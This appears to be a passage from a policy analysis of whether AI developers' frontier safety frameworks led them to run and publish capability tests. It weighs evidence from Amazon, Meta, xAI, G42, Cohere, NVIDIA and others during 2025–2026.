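The best case that testing really spread rests on what changed after early 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only signatories publishing substantial capability results with their models. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Amazon, xAI and Meta reported capability tests for eleven models. They published unflattering results, including Nova 2 Lite's radiological uplift and Muse Spark's high-risk rating, and Amazon and Meta described how they strengthened safeguards in response. One test involved nearly 800 people, which a company would be unlikely to pay for just to make its policy document look good.

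Amazon is the best example of a framework leading a developer to report capability tests, because it published results early and tied them to its own thresholds. Meta is also an example from 2026 onward, though its framework explains less of its reporting. xAI is a partial example because it published tests regularly but did not apply its thresholds. It released models that exceeded one of them and never disclosed this.

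The opposing argument is that companies wrote frameworks to meet a summit deadline and then carried on as before. Five of the late adopters published in the week before the Paris summit, and Meta's next model came with less information about severe risks than Llama 3 had. G42 fits this description best on the public record, because its first transparency report contained no result for either of its thresholds and no completed outside review. Meta fits it during the Llama 4 period, although it used the framework's method for some hacking tests. Cohere differs because its framework never called for tests of catastrophic capabilities, so the company could follow it without running any.

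A company may use its framework without publishing test results. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be better at helping companies develop their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account. Microsoft could be an example if it screened MAI-Thinking-1 and correctly stopped there. Naver and Magic could be too, since their boards may receive test results that neither company has promised to publish. This explanation is less plausible for NVIDIA, which promised to put all relevant risk data in its model cards, so readers should be able to tell from the Nemotron cards whether it uses its framework.
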